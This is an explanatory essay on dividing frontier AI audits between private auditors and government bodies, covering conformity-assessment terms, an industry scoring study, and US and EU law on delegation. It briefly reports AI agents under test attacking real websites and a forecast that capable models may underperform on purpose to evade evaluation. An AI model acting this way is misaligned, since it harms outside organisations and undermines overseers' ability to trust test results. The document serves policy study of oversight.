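# Who should audit advanced AI: private auditors, government approval and how the work can be divided

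## Audits, certificates and government approval: the basic terms

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI developer, its safeguards or one of its models against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Most of the debate about who should do these audits concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private evaluators already test some of these models, and so do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments can audit advanced AI themselves, support a market of private auditors, or do both.

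Testing, certification and government approval differ greatly, mostly in who could have stopped a model's release. In ordinary speech, though, all three make a model sound about equally safe.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it completes a simulated network break-in, and an auditor may use the result as one piece of evidence among several. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term "verification" for confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. The meaning of "audit" is still unsettled. Stein and colleagues count exploratory testing as auditing, whereas in ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checks of this kind, an audit needs requirements set beforehand.

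### Five steps

An audit with consequences breaks down into five jobs, and one body need not do them all.

1. Writing the criteria: deciding what the model or the company must satisfy, and by what method a tester will find out.
2. Collecting the evidence: running the tests, reading the records, interviewing staff.
3. Judging the evidence: comparing it with the criteria and writing the report.
4. Taking the binding decision: permitting or forbidding the release.
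5. Overseeing whoever did the earlier steps: checking their competence and honesty, and removing them if need be.

Stein and colleagues consider developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it, and then ask who audits the auditor. For brevity, they leave out what follows the report, such as enforcement. The binding decision should be treated as a separate step, though, because a government could in principle delegate nearly all the other work and still make that decision itself.

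Criteria probably deserve more suspicion than they get. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot, which can meet a safety standard for its cord and still have a dangerous heating element (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). This can happen even when the tester has checked the cord carefully and honestly.

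Testing collects evidence by recording a characteristic of the object. Carnahan and Phelps state that it does not include an attestation, which is a formal statement that the object meets the requirements. Someone makes that statement later, after reviewing the evidence and reaching a conclusion. The statement is a certification when a recognised body independent of the company issues it. ISO points out in a note to its definition that even this assurance does not by itself give a contractual or other legal guarantee.

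ISO calls the conclusion behind a certificate a "decision", which can be confused with government approval. A private certifier makes a decision in ISO's sense every time it finds that a product meets a standard. Government approval is a public authority's own decision, with legal effect, that a company may release a product or that an organisation may operate.

### One release, checked twice

An invented company, Calder, is about to release a model called Larch. Under Calder's safety policy, Larch with its safeguards on may give useful help with at most 5% of test requests for assistance with a cyberattack. Calder hires a testing firm for three weeks and gives it black-box access, meaning its staff can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look at the model's internals. They send 500 requests and get useful help with 12, or 2.4%. The firm reports that Larch meets Calder's criterion but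 recommends tightening one safeguard. Calder's executives read the report, leave the safeguard as it is and release Larch on the planned date. Only the firm's customers oversee it, and they can choose not to hire it again.

In another version of the example, Calder is in a country whose legislature has created a licensing authority for frontier models. The authority has published a criterion of 1%. Its staff demand white-box access, which Calder must grant. This includes access to internals such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the values it computes while running). The staff send the same 500 requests and get the same 12 answers. Because 12 is more than 1% of 500, they find that Larch fails, and the authority refuses permission until Calder repairs the safeguard and Larch passes a retest. Calder can appeal to a court, and a legislative committee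 reviews the authority's work each year.

The same 12 answers pass in one country and fail in the other because the criteria differ. A public authority could just as easily have chosen 5% or an even laxer criterion. Public status has effects, but they are separate from how strict the criterion is.

The authority's approval changes what Calder may lawfully do, while the firm's report has only the effect that Calder's contract and its own policy give it. This is true even if the firm's staff are better scientists than the authority's and wrote a better report.

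Access differs in much the same way. The firm sees what Calder agreed to show it. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information today typically do so through bespoke contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work. The authority can demand access, but only because the invented statute lets it. A public body without such a power has to ask. UK AISI, for example, tests frontier models but is not a regulator.

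The firm can decline to endorse Larch or withdraw a certificate it has issued, but Larch can still be sold. In ISO's vocabulary, withdrawal means that the body that issued a statement revokes it. If the authority refuses or revokes its permission, selling Larch is unlawful.

Finally, suppose both checks missed something and a criminal uses Larch to shut down a hospital's computers. The testing firm answers to Calder for careless work, within the limits of their contract, and whether the hospital could also sue the firm depends on the country's liability law. The officials who signed off answer to the legislature and the courts for the approval. Calder is, or should be, responsible for its product in either country. A sign-off that also removed the developer's liability would give it a separate and much larger benefit.

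### Four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues distinguish four types of auditor. Calder's testing firm is one type, and the authority's staff are another. The table applies these types to Larch and lists the pressures and strengths that Stein and colleagues draw from the literature on auditing.

| Auditor | In Larch's case | Pressure on its judgement | Resources and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Calder's own safety team | The company's private interests | Available at once; knows the product and has internal access |
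| Chosen by the auditee | The testing firm that Calder hires | Leniency helps it win the next contract | Flexible supply of specialists; access may depend on security clearance |
| Appointed by a public body | A firm that the authority picks and sends to Calder | Good work helps it win the next appointment | Specialists, but slow public tendering; access may depend on security clearance |
| Public body | The authority's own staff | Public scrutiny | Legal mandates and clearances; inflexible resources; expertise grows if the public cares about the issue |

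Stein and colleagues call these idealised types, and they warn that many publicly appointed auditors now have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting. A single audit can also mix the types. For example, Calder's engineers will probably help gather the evidence, whoever judges it. An arrangement in which the audited company both selects and pays its auditor is usually called "auditee-pays".

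ISO sorts the same people differently, into first, second and third parties. A first party is the company that provides the product, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the company and has no such interest. If an outside consultant acts on a company's behalf and under its control, ISO still classes the work as first-party. So if Calder dictates what the testing firm may examine and how it may word its findings, Calder is in effect checking itself. ISO also warns against confusing its three parties with the parties to a contract, so the existence of a contract doesn't settle which kind of party the testing firm is.

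A regulator's approval is not strictly a "certification" in ISO's sense, although many governments call their approvals certificates. ISO treats regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users, and it has no special term for a second party's attestation.

### Hiring, delegating and recognising

Private firms can enter a government's checking process by several legal routes, which political debate tends to confuse. The simplest is outsourcing, in which someone buys audit or testing work under contract. Calder outsources when it hires the testing firm. The authority can also outsource by paying a laboratory to send the 500 requests and return the answers, while the authority's own officials judge the numbers and make the decision. In both cases, the buyer keeps whatever legal duty it had before.

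Delegation goes further, in that the authority lets a private person or body perform part of the authority's own legal task under its supervision. If the authority delegates the judging of cyberattack tests to a firm, the firm's finding that Larch meets the 1% criterion has the same legal effect as an official's finding would have had.

With recognition, private bodies issue certificates under their own names, and the authority accepts those certificates as proof that a product meets a requirement. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) works roughly like this. According to Carnahan and Phelps, it recognises private bodies as Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories for products used at work, and then keeps auditing them.

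Delegation and recognition can be hard to tell apart. In the United States, radio transmitters need certification from a private body approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Stein and colleagues observe that private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio devices, while the public body judges only the auditors. Whether such a scheme is delegation or recognition depends on whether the certifier or the agency gives the product its permission, which the word "certified" on the box does not show.

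An agency can also choose how much of the private work to accept. In a companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) distinguish relying on test results from relying on certificates. An agency that accepts only test results has to trust the laboratory's competence, the standard and the test method. If it accepts the certificate, it must also trust the certifier. In either case, they advise the agency to manage and oversee the programme, and say it may also act as the approval authority. NIST's guidance does not affect the regulatory decisions that a statute assigns to an agency.

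The power to oversee assessment bodies is also separate from the power to control products. A US federal regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 26.60*, defines a "designating authority", which can name, monitor, suspend and remove assessment bodies, and a "regulatory authority", which has the legal right to control the use or sale of products and can take enforcement action. A body that is only a designating authority could remove Calder's testing firm from its list but could not take Larch off the market.

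### Laboratories, auditors and certifiers

A private body must comply with two international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065, and with OSHA's own rules to be recognised by OSHA. The two standards belong to a family that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly for organisations that do the checking. Each covers a different kind of competence.

ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory that meets them should be able to produce valid results, so its proper output in Larch's case is the figure of 12 in 500 and an explanation of how its staff got it.

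ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. Such a body might certify that Calder's information security arrangements meet ISO 27001, a widely used standard. The certificate would be evidence of good internal procedures at Calder, but it would not show whether Larch helps people break into hospitals.

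ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Such a body could assess the laboratory's report against a standard for models and certify Larch itself, if a suitable standard existed. Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditing as a whole needs meaningful safety and security standards, and strong incentives to comply with them.

Certificates can also become outdated, so certifiers often repeat some of the checks to see whether a certificate still holds, a practice called surveillance. The FCC, for example, requires its private certifiers to obtain samples from suppliers or the market, check them and report every year. An annual cycle may suit radio transmitters but looks slow for AI systems. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around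 it.

Accreditation is the official recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these bodies attest to their own compliance with it and also assess one another. Because the private chain of checking ends with them, a regulator has a reason to keep some oversight itself. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would work to standards requiring government approval.

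These distinctions became urgent in 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites and the heads of leading AI companies committed to outside auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. It also reports that California has passed two laws, one creating a registry of evaluators and the other setting standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would employ evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

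## Deciding which audits need a public body

A government that distrusts tests paid for by AI companies could run every test itself, but it would have to find the staff. Other industries already divide such work between public and private bodies. To find a rule for dividing AI audits, Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from those industries and recorded who develops each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

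Eight of the nine regimes are American. They cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio devices, the auditing of company accounts, the monitoring of risk in financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's supervision of large online platforms. All nine are in sectors that governments treat as critical infrastructure and that, judging by their patents, innovate quickly.

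### What makes an audit critical

Stein and colleagues describe the need for auditing with seven "demand-side factors". Four of them make up what they call criticality.

- Risk uncertainty is how hard it is to predict and measure the industry's risks. They estimate it from the total length of the relevant ISO standards and the share of standards still in development.
- Harm to outsiders is how badly third parties would suffer if something went wrong, and how exposed they are. For this they use the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, which rates the impact and likelihood of each event.
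- Verification cost is the effort of establishing that a company conforms to the rules. They could not get data on what audits cost, so they rate how invasive the tests are, from checks made at a distance to experiments in the place where people use the product.
- Information sensitivity is the damage that someone could do with the material an auditor has to see. They rate it by how tightly government rules restrict access to that material.

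They argue that if these four are high, a government should put audit quality ahead of speed and price, which favours independent auditors with deep access.

The other three factors have more to do with whether a public body could handle the work. Market concentration matters because a few large firms need fewer audits than thousands of small ones. Skill specificity is how rare the expertise is, estimated from salaries. Public salience is how much people care about the industry's risks, estimated from the number of Google News results. A public body can build up its staff more easily when people care about those risks.

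### Scoring the nine industries

Each factor scores 1 if it is low, 2 if medium and 3 if high, and an industry's score is the plain average. For nuclear cybersecurity, the summary table in Stein and colleagues' appendix counts four high factors and two medium ones:

(4 × 3 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 16 / 6 ≈ 2.67

The high factors are harm to outsiders, information sensitivity, market concentration and public salience. However, the paper's worked example of the same industry also includes three medium factors (risk uncertainty, verification cost and skill specificity). Averaging all seven gives a score of 18 / 7, or about 2.57. The score is the highest of the nine either way.

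Aviation has three high factors and four medium ones, for an average of 17/7, or 2.43. Accounting has three medium factors and four low ones, for an average of 10/7, or 1.43.

These averages are a poor measure of criticality because they include all the factors, so a nuclear security analyst's salary counts for as much as a reactor accident. The third column of the table therefore averages only the four criticality factors, using the individual ratings in the appendix.

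| Regime | Published average | Criticality factors only | Audit steps involving the public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.67 | 2.50 | All three |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 | 2.50 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 2.25 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 1.75 | All three |
| Government contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | 1.75 | Two of three |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | 2.00 | Developing the audit |
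| Financial securities | 1.50 | 1.50 | Developing the audit |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 1.75 | Developing the audit |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 1.50 | Developing the audit |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | 1.50 to 3.00 | Limited in 2024 |

Advanced AI's score is a range because Stein and colleagues gave six of its seven factors two possible ratings. The lower ratings give it five medium factors and two low ones, for a score of 12 / 7. The higher ratings give it six high factors and one medium, for a score of 20 / 7. Some inputs are assumptions. For market concentration, for example, they imagined six AI companies, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. The usual index of concentration adds the squares of these shares. The total is 1,875, and anything above 1,000 counts as high.

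On the criticality factors alone, AI could score the same as company accounts or higher than nuclear cybersecurity. That range is too wide to guide government policy on AI as a whole, so the useful part of the study is its recommendations for particular kinds of AI audit.

### The three steps, applied to Larch

The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it or appoint the auditor. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised. The second step is to identify who has the staff, expertise and access to do the audit, or could acquire them efficiently. If many audits are needed and they require no sensitive information, that favours private firms. The third step is to choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers to the first two.

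They apply these steps to three kinds of AI audit. Governance audits examine how a company manages risk, mostly through its documents. Security audits check whether outsiders could access the company's software and data. Model audits examine the AI itself. These include benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), adversarial tests (attempts to make the model misbehave), and studies of the model's effects on people and society.

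They conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in model audits that concern critical risks, need white-box or grey-box access (full or partial access to the model's internals) and expose sensitive information. A market of private auditors could do governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks. The public body would accredit these auditors, set quality standards and penalise auditors that fail to meet them.

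Suppose Calder, the invented company from the previous section, wants an auditor to confirm how well its model Larch answers exam questions. The auditor runs Larch on a published benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reports the score. This audit is non-critical because the run is automatic and reveals no secrets, and a wrong result would mislead some customers but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The private market is also the more efficient choice, since many firms employ engineers who can do the audit and each new version of Larch needs another run. Calder can hire an accredited firm, and the public body can review the firm's work.

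Now suppose auditors want to know whether Larch could break into a hospital's network if a criminal got past its safeguards. Testers build software around the model to draw out its full ability, and they examine its internals. The work is slow and manual, nobody can confidently predict how the capability would be used, and the findings could help an attacker. All four criticality factors are high. Only a few companies train such models, so a public body might keep up with the number of tests even if it works slowly. It would need people with rare skills, though, and could appoint outside specialists with security clearance. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of auditing staff in all.

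They also suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. Calder's engineers could help collect evidence, because they know the system best. But if they also helped judge the evidence, the audit would lose some of the independence that was the reason for involving a public body.

Much testing falls between these two cases. A biologist might test whether Larch will help with a weapon, using only ordinary prompts. The risk is critical and the answers are sensitive, but the access is black-box. Read literally, the recommendation requires all three of its conditions, so this test would not qualify. The paper's abstract is looser and calls for public involvement in safety-critical model evaluations, "especially" grey-box and white-box ones. The looser version makes more sense, since a leaked recipe is just as dangerous however the tester obtained it.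 *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a treaty, uses the same division of work and also advises that public auditors with security clearances handle critical risks. This suggests the framework has been influential, but it isn't evidence that the division works.

### What nine cases can support

Stein and colleagues say they describe what regulators do, without measuring whether the audits are effective. They base their advice on the assumption, following the economist Claude Ménard's theory of hybrid governance, that governance works when the auditor's characteristics fit the industry's conditions. This is plausible, but all their advice depends on it. If an industry has the wrong auditors because of its political history, governments that follow the table could copy the mistake.

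Financial securities may be such a case. They have the least public involvement of the nine, and Stein and colleagues rate the potential harm to outsiders as low. The event they looked up in the risk register was a technology failure at a retail bank, which has little to do with misjudging the risk of a security. Their bibliography includes an article on how credit rating agencies failed before the financial crisis. Accounting is also rated low because the register had no matching event, though the paper mentions the Enron scandal elsewhere.

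The measure of risk uncertainty is also odd. Civil aviation gets a medium rating because it has about 3,450 pages of ISO standards, and more than 2,000 pages is enough for that rating. Yet only 8% of its standards are in development, which suggests that the industry knows its risks. The reasoning for counting pages is that greater risks call for more standards and that some share of those risks goes undetected, but a long rulebook could equally be a sign of experience.

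Some ratings don't follow the study's own cut-offs. The study rates medical software high for harm to outsiders, but that rating is based on an accident with dangerous goods that has "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1% to 5%, which the cut-offs class as low. It rates radio devices low for risk uncertainty, but roughly 5,000 relevant pages of standards should make them medium. With both ratings corrected, the criticality of medical software falls from 2.25 to 1.75 and that of radio devices rises from 1.75 to 2.00. Radio devices then rank as more critical than medical software, although a public agency takes part in every step for medical software and leaves most of the work on radio devices to private firms.

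Two changes like these matter when there are only nine cases. The contrast between nuclear plants and company accounts remains after both changes, but the middle of the ranking should carry very little weight.

### Which scores for AI have changed since 2024

AI's score for harm to outsiders covered the full range, from low to high, because the 2023 risk register listed no AI risk. The 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Dan Jarvis, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on the use and capability of AI, alongside chapters on climate change, pollution and other subjects. Such long-term challenges are still hard to score, because the scoring method needs the impact and likelihood of a single event.

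The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. Defence Online (2026) reports that the register has seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water, data and police systems, and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Defence Online does not name AI itself as one of the new risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. In 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For comparison, Stein and colleagues rated the risk of a nuclear accident as high even though its likelihood was below 0.2%, because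 the register lists its impact as catastrophic. The experts' figures are forecasts, and a loss of $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths. Even so, a "low" rating for AI is difficult to defend in 2026, particularly after AI agents under test attacked real organisations' websites.

Information sensitivity has probably risen as well for dangerous capabilities, though not for ordinary exam benchmarks. Stein and colleagues rated it low for AI in 2024 because few rules restricted information sharing, and they expected that to change. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now withhold details of how someone might use their models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in case publishing them helps an attacker.

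Uncertainty about the risks seems to have stayed high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which shares an author, Robert Trager, with the 2024 study, finds that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier AI existed. The volume of these standards is therefore a misleading measure of how well anyone understands the newer models.

The growing difficulty of verification complicates the private auditors' share of the work. Benchmarks are still easy to run, but their scores have become harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues list several problems, including contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in its training data, and doubts about whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform badly on purpose. To rule that out, an auditor may need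 to look inside the model, which a black-box test does not allow.

### Whether the conclusion survives other weights

Equal weights are arbitrary, but some comparisons do not depend on them. Aviation and nuclear cybersecurity each score at least as high as accounting on all seven factors, so no choice of weights can put accounting ahead of either. Weights can change the order further down the table. For example, power grids (2.2) overtake medical software (2.0) if information sensitivity counts double among the criticality factors.

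The result for the white-box cyber test of Larch is as secure as the aviation comparison, because the test scores 3 on all four criticality factors and so averages 3 with any weights. Anyone who wants Calder to choose the auditor for that test has to dispute the ratings or the assumption that criticality calls for independence.

The benchmark is less secure. Suppose it takes the high ratings for risk uncertainty and harm that apply to frontier AI as a whole, and low ratings for verification cost and information sensitivity. If *w* is the combined weight of the first two factors, the score is:

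3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the benchmark scores 2, the same as power grid cybersecurity. If the two risk factors have 80% of the weight, split evenly, the benchmark scores 2.6 and nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.5. A policymaker who cares mostly about the size of the risk would then have to send simple benchmarks to a public body.

Rating the risk of the particular audit, as in step one, avoids this. A general knowledge exam then drops to low risk, but a multiple-choice test that Calder uses to show that Larch knows nothing useful about making pathogens does not, even though it is also a black-box benchmark and just as easy to run. The consequences of the result are a better guide than the testing method, and the case for private benchmarks holds only where little depends on the score.

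### Security and governance audits

Stein and colleagues are inconsistent about security audits. In one passage they group these audits with unstandardised methods and call them sensitive for national security. Later they describe governance and security audits as "more standardized" and suggest private auditors for them, except for certain security audits that involve harmful information. That exception may have to be large. Checking that Calder trains its staff and controls its passwords is routine work for a private firm. Testing whether a foreign intelligence service could steal Larch's weights looks much more like the cyber test, since the report would show an attacker how to steal them.

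Governance audits also need to be divided. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Compliance reviews have fairly clear criteria and suit private auditors. An adequacy review requires a judgement about how much danger the public should accept from a technology that nobody understands well. The 2024 study's reasoning supports public involvement in that judgement.

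### The case for mostly private auditing

Brundage and colleagues instead want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and adapt slowly to new kinds of model. Much of their proposal concerns the safety and security practices of whole companies, where the 2024 study also favours private auditors. The two differ mainly over tests of dangerous capabilities.

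On those tests, some of their own evidence favours public bodies. They report that testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release. They also found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, while a small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes had tried something deeper. Governments can evidently do some of this work, though this does not prove that they can do it on a large scale.

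They also argue that a single institution auditing all frontier AI would have a great deal of control over the technology, while a private market spreads that control among bodies with different incentives. None of the seven demand-side factors covers this concentration of control. Stein and colleagues do accept that politics, corruption or officials' hopes of a later job in the industry can compromise a public auditor, so a high criticality score is a reason for an independent auditor and only indirectly a reason for a government one.

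Appointing private auditors from a pool of specialist firms would partly address both concerns, because the company could not reward leniency with another contract and several organisations would share the work. The division of work could also change over time. According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in medicine, aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. Private firms could likewise take on more white-box cyber tests if testers settle on a reliable method, but the models may change too quickly for any method to stay reliable for long.

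## What the law lets a government delegate to private bodies

A government may lack the legal power to delegate an AI audit to private specialists, even if it has good reasons to do so. In the United States, the main obstacle is the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that courts have developed since the 1930s. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the rule as a ban on giving a private actor unsupervised governmental authority.

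The doctrine applies only if a private body uses government power. Calder can hire any firm to test Larch, and can follow the firm's advice or ignore it. The constitutional problem starts when a federal law makes the firm's verdict binding on Calder. State laws must instead satisfy the state's own constitution and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

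Two Supreme Court cases about coal set the basic limits on delegation to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with mine workers and bound smaller competitors to the results. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers were private businesses whose interests could conflict with those of the firms they regulated. An AI equivalent would be a committee of the largest developers writing the safety tests that a start-up had to pass.

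Congress amended the act, and in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) the Court approved a milder arrangement. Boards of coal producers, who were as self-interested as before, could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telecommunications services. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and the revenues of the carriers that pay into it. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and sets the rate carriers pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that the agency's consent is enough, "regardless of how freely given".

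The doctrine stops a private body from regulating Calder on its own authority, but it does little to ensure that the audit is any good. If a private laboratory tested Larch and an agency with no AI specialists approved every report the laboratory sent, the arrangement could still be constitutional.

### Horse racing and private enforcement

The most useful recent cases for AI are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The US government's filing in one of the cases, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), explains that Congress modelled the scheme on securities regulation, where private bodies propose rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)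 supervises them.

Congress did not at first give the FTC the power to change the Authority's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's view. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FTC had too little control. Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, as the SEC can. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, have both since accepted the rule-making.

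The appeals courts disagree about the horseracing Authority's enforcement powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider their horseracing judgments in light of *Consumers' Research*, including the Eighth Circuit's judgment in *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission* (SCOTUSblog). The Sixth Circuit upheld the powers again that December, and the Fifth Circuit struck them down again in June 2026.

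Judge Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, objected that the Authority could investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a penalty from scratch, but only after it is imposed, and the penalty applies at once unless an official suspends it. One vet, for example, forgot to clear two buckets of a newly banned substance out of his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency, upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. If someone settles with the Authority, the FTC may never examine the case.

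The Sixth Circuit reads the same statute more generously. It considers the Authority subordinate because a judge, and potentially the FTC, can review its penalties, and because the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. The challengers had also attacked the statute as a whole, so they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully.

Sauer and colleagues give an example of a lawful use, in which the Authority watches a race video to count how often a jockey struck a horse, and the FTC can then watch the same video and decide for itself. The example is persuasive for a video but much less so for a white-box test of Larch that took specialists three weeks. An agency could reach its own decision about that test only if it had the full records and staff who could repeat the important parts.

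In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get FTC permission before issuing a subpoena or filing an enforcement suit. The US government has since asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. That request was pending when the Congressional Research Service published its briefing on 8 September 2026.

The D.C. Circuit ruled more narrowly in Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that supervises US securities brokers under the SEC, and most brokers cannot do business without belonging to it. FINRA was trying to expel a brokerage, Alpine, through a fast-track procedure. The court found that FINRA likely could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits, but it let FINRA continue its hearing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that the ruling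 was preliminary.

These cases suggest that a private body may advise, test and propose as long as a public agency has real power to review its work and overrule it, on policy as well as on law. The agency should also have to approve any penalty that could put a company out of business before the penalty takes effect. For now, appeals courts disagree about whether the agency must also give approval before a private body opens an investigation or demands documents.

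### When an agency hires contractors

Federal agencies that buy audit work must also follow procurement law, which bars contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions". The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. They include applying the law in ways that bind the government or significantly affect someone's life, liberty or property. Gathering information for officials and advising them normally fall outside the definition.

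Of the five audit steps, the rule most clearly covers the binding decision. Guidance from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy in 2011 reserves the approval of federal licensing actions for officials. It also reserves decisions about the content of regulations, so a contractor may draft binding criteria for Larch, but an official has to adopt them. Running the tests is ordinary contract work.

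Judging the results is harder to classify. A contractor's finding that Larch fails is advice if an official can weigh it and disagree, but it becomes a decision if the agency automatically issues a refusal after every such finding. The 2011 guidance warns about contractor work so extensive that it effectively pre-empts the officials' own judgement, which is a stricter position than the Supreme Court took on rubber-stamping. The fifth step, overseeing the auditors, can be divided similarly. An agency can pay experts to inspect a laboratory, but officials should decide whether to remove that laboratory from an approved list.

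The rule limits agencies' contracts but does not bind Congress. Congress can authorise other arrangements by statute, as it did in letting the Federal Aviation Administration use private people to approve aircraft designs. Those arrangements must still satisfy the Constitution.

### The European rule

The European Union's equivalent is the Meroni doctrine, named after a steel company's 1958 case. Meroni challenged charges under a scrap-metal scheme that the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had left to private bodies in Brussels. The Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it strictly supervises their use. It may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution to which the treaty gave it. The Court took a more flexible view of public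 EU agencies in 2014, when it let the European Securities and Markets Authority keep a power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The legislation had set precise conditions for this power, and courts could review each use. For Larch, a European institution could probably pay a private laboratory to count how often the model helps with cyberattacks and compare the result with a 1% limit, but it could not let the laboratory choose the limit.

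### A FINRA for frontier AI

In 2026 several people proposed a private regulator for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, traces the idea from his own proposal in April to a Google policy paper in June and an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in July. Days after the essay, news emerged of a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, under which the new body would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input.

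The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that month that the industry and the administration could soon agree on the idea. By October the administration seemed to prefer something looser. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that President Trump backs voluntary outside audits, that Bessent wants the industry to police itself, and that a new task force has 120 days to report on what the federal government should be responsible for. The FINRA plan may never become law, but Thomas's version is detailed enough to test against the cases.

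He would require any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to join the body. A levy on providers of computing power would fund it. Its technical staff would draft the rules and design the tests, while separate enforcement staff would audit developers. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on its board by two or three. A government supervisor, built out of CAISI, would approve the rules, hear appeals and be able to enforce the rules itself.

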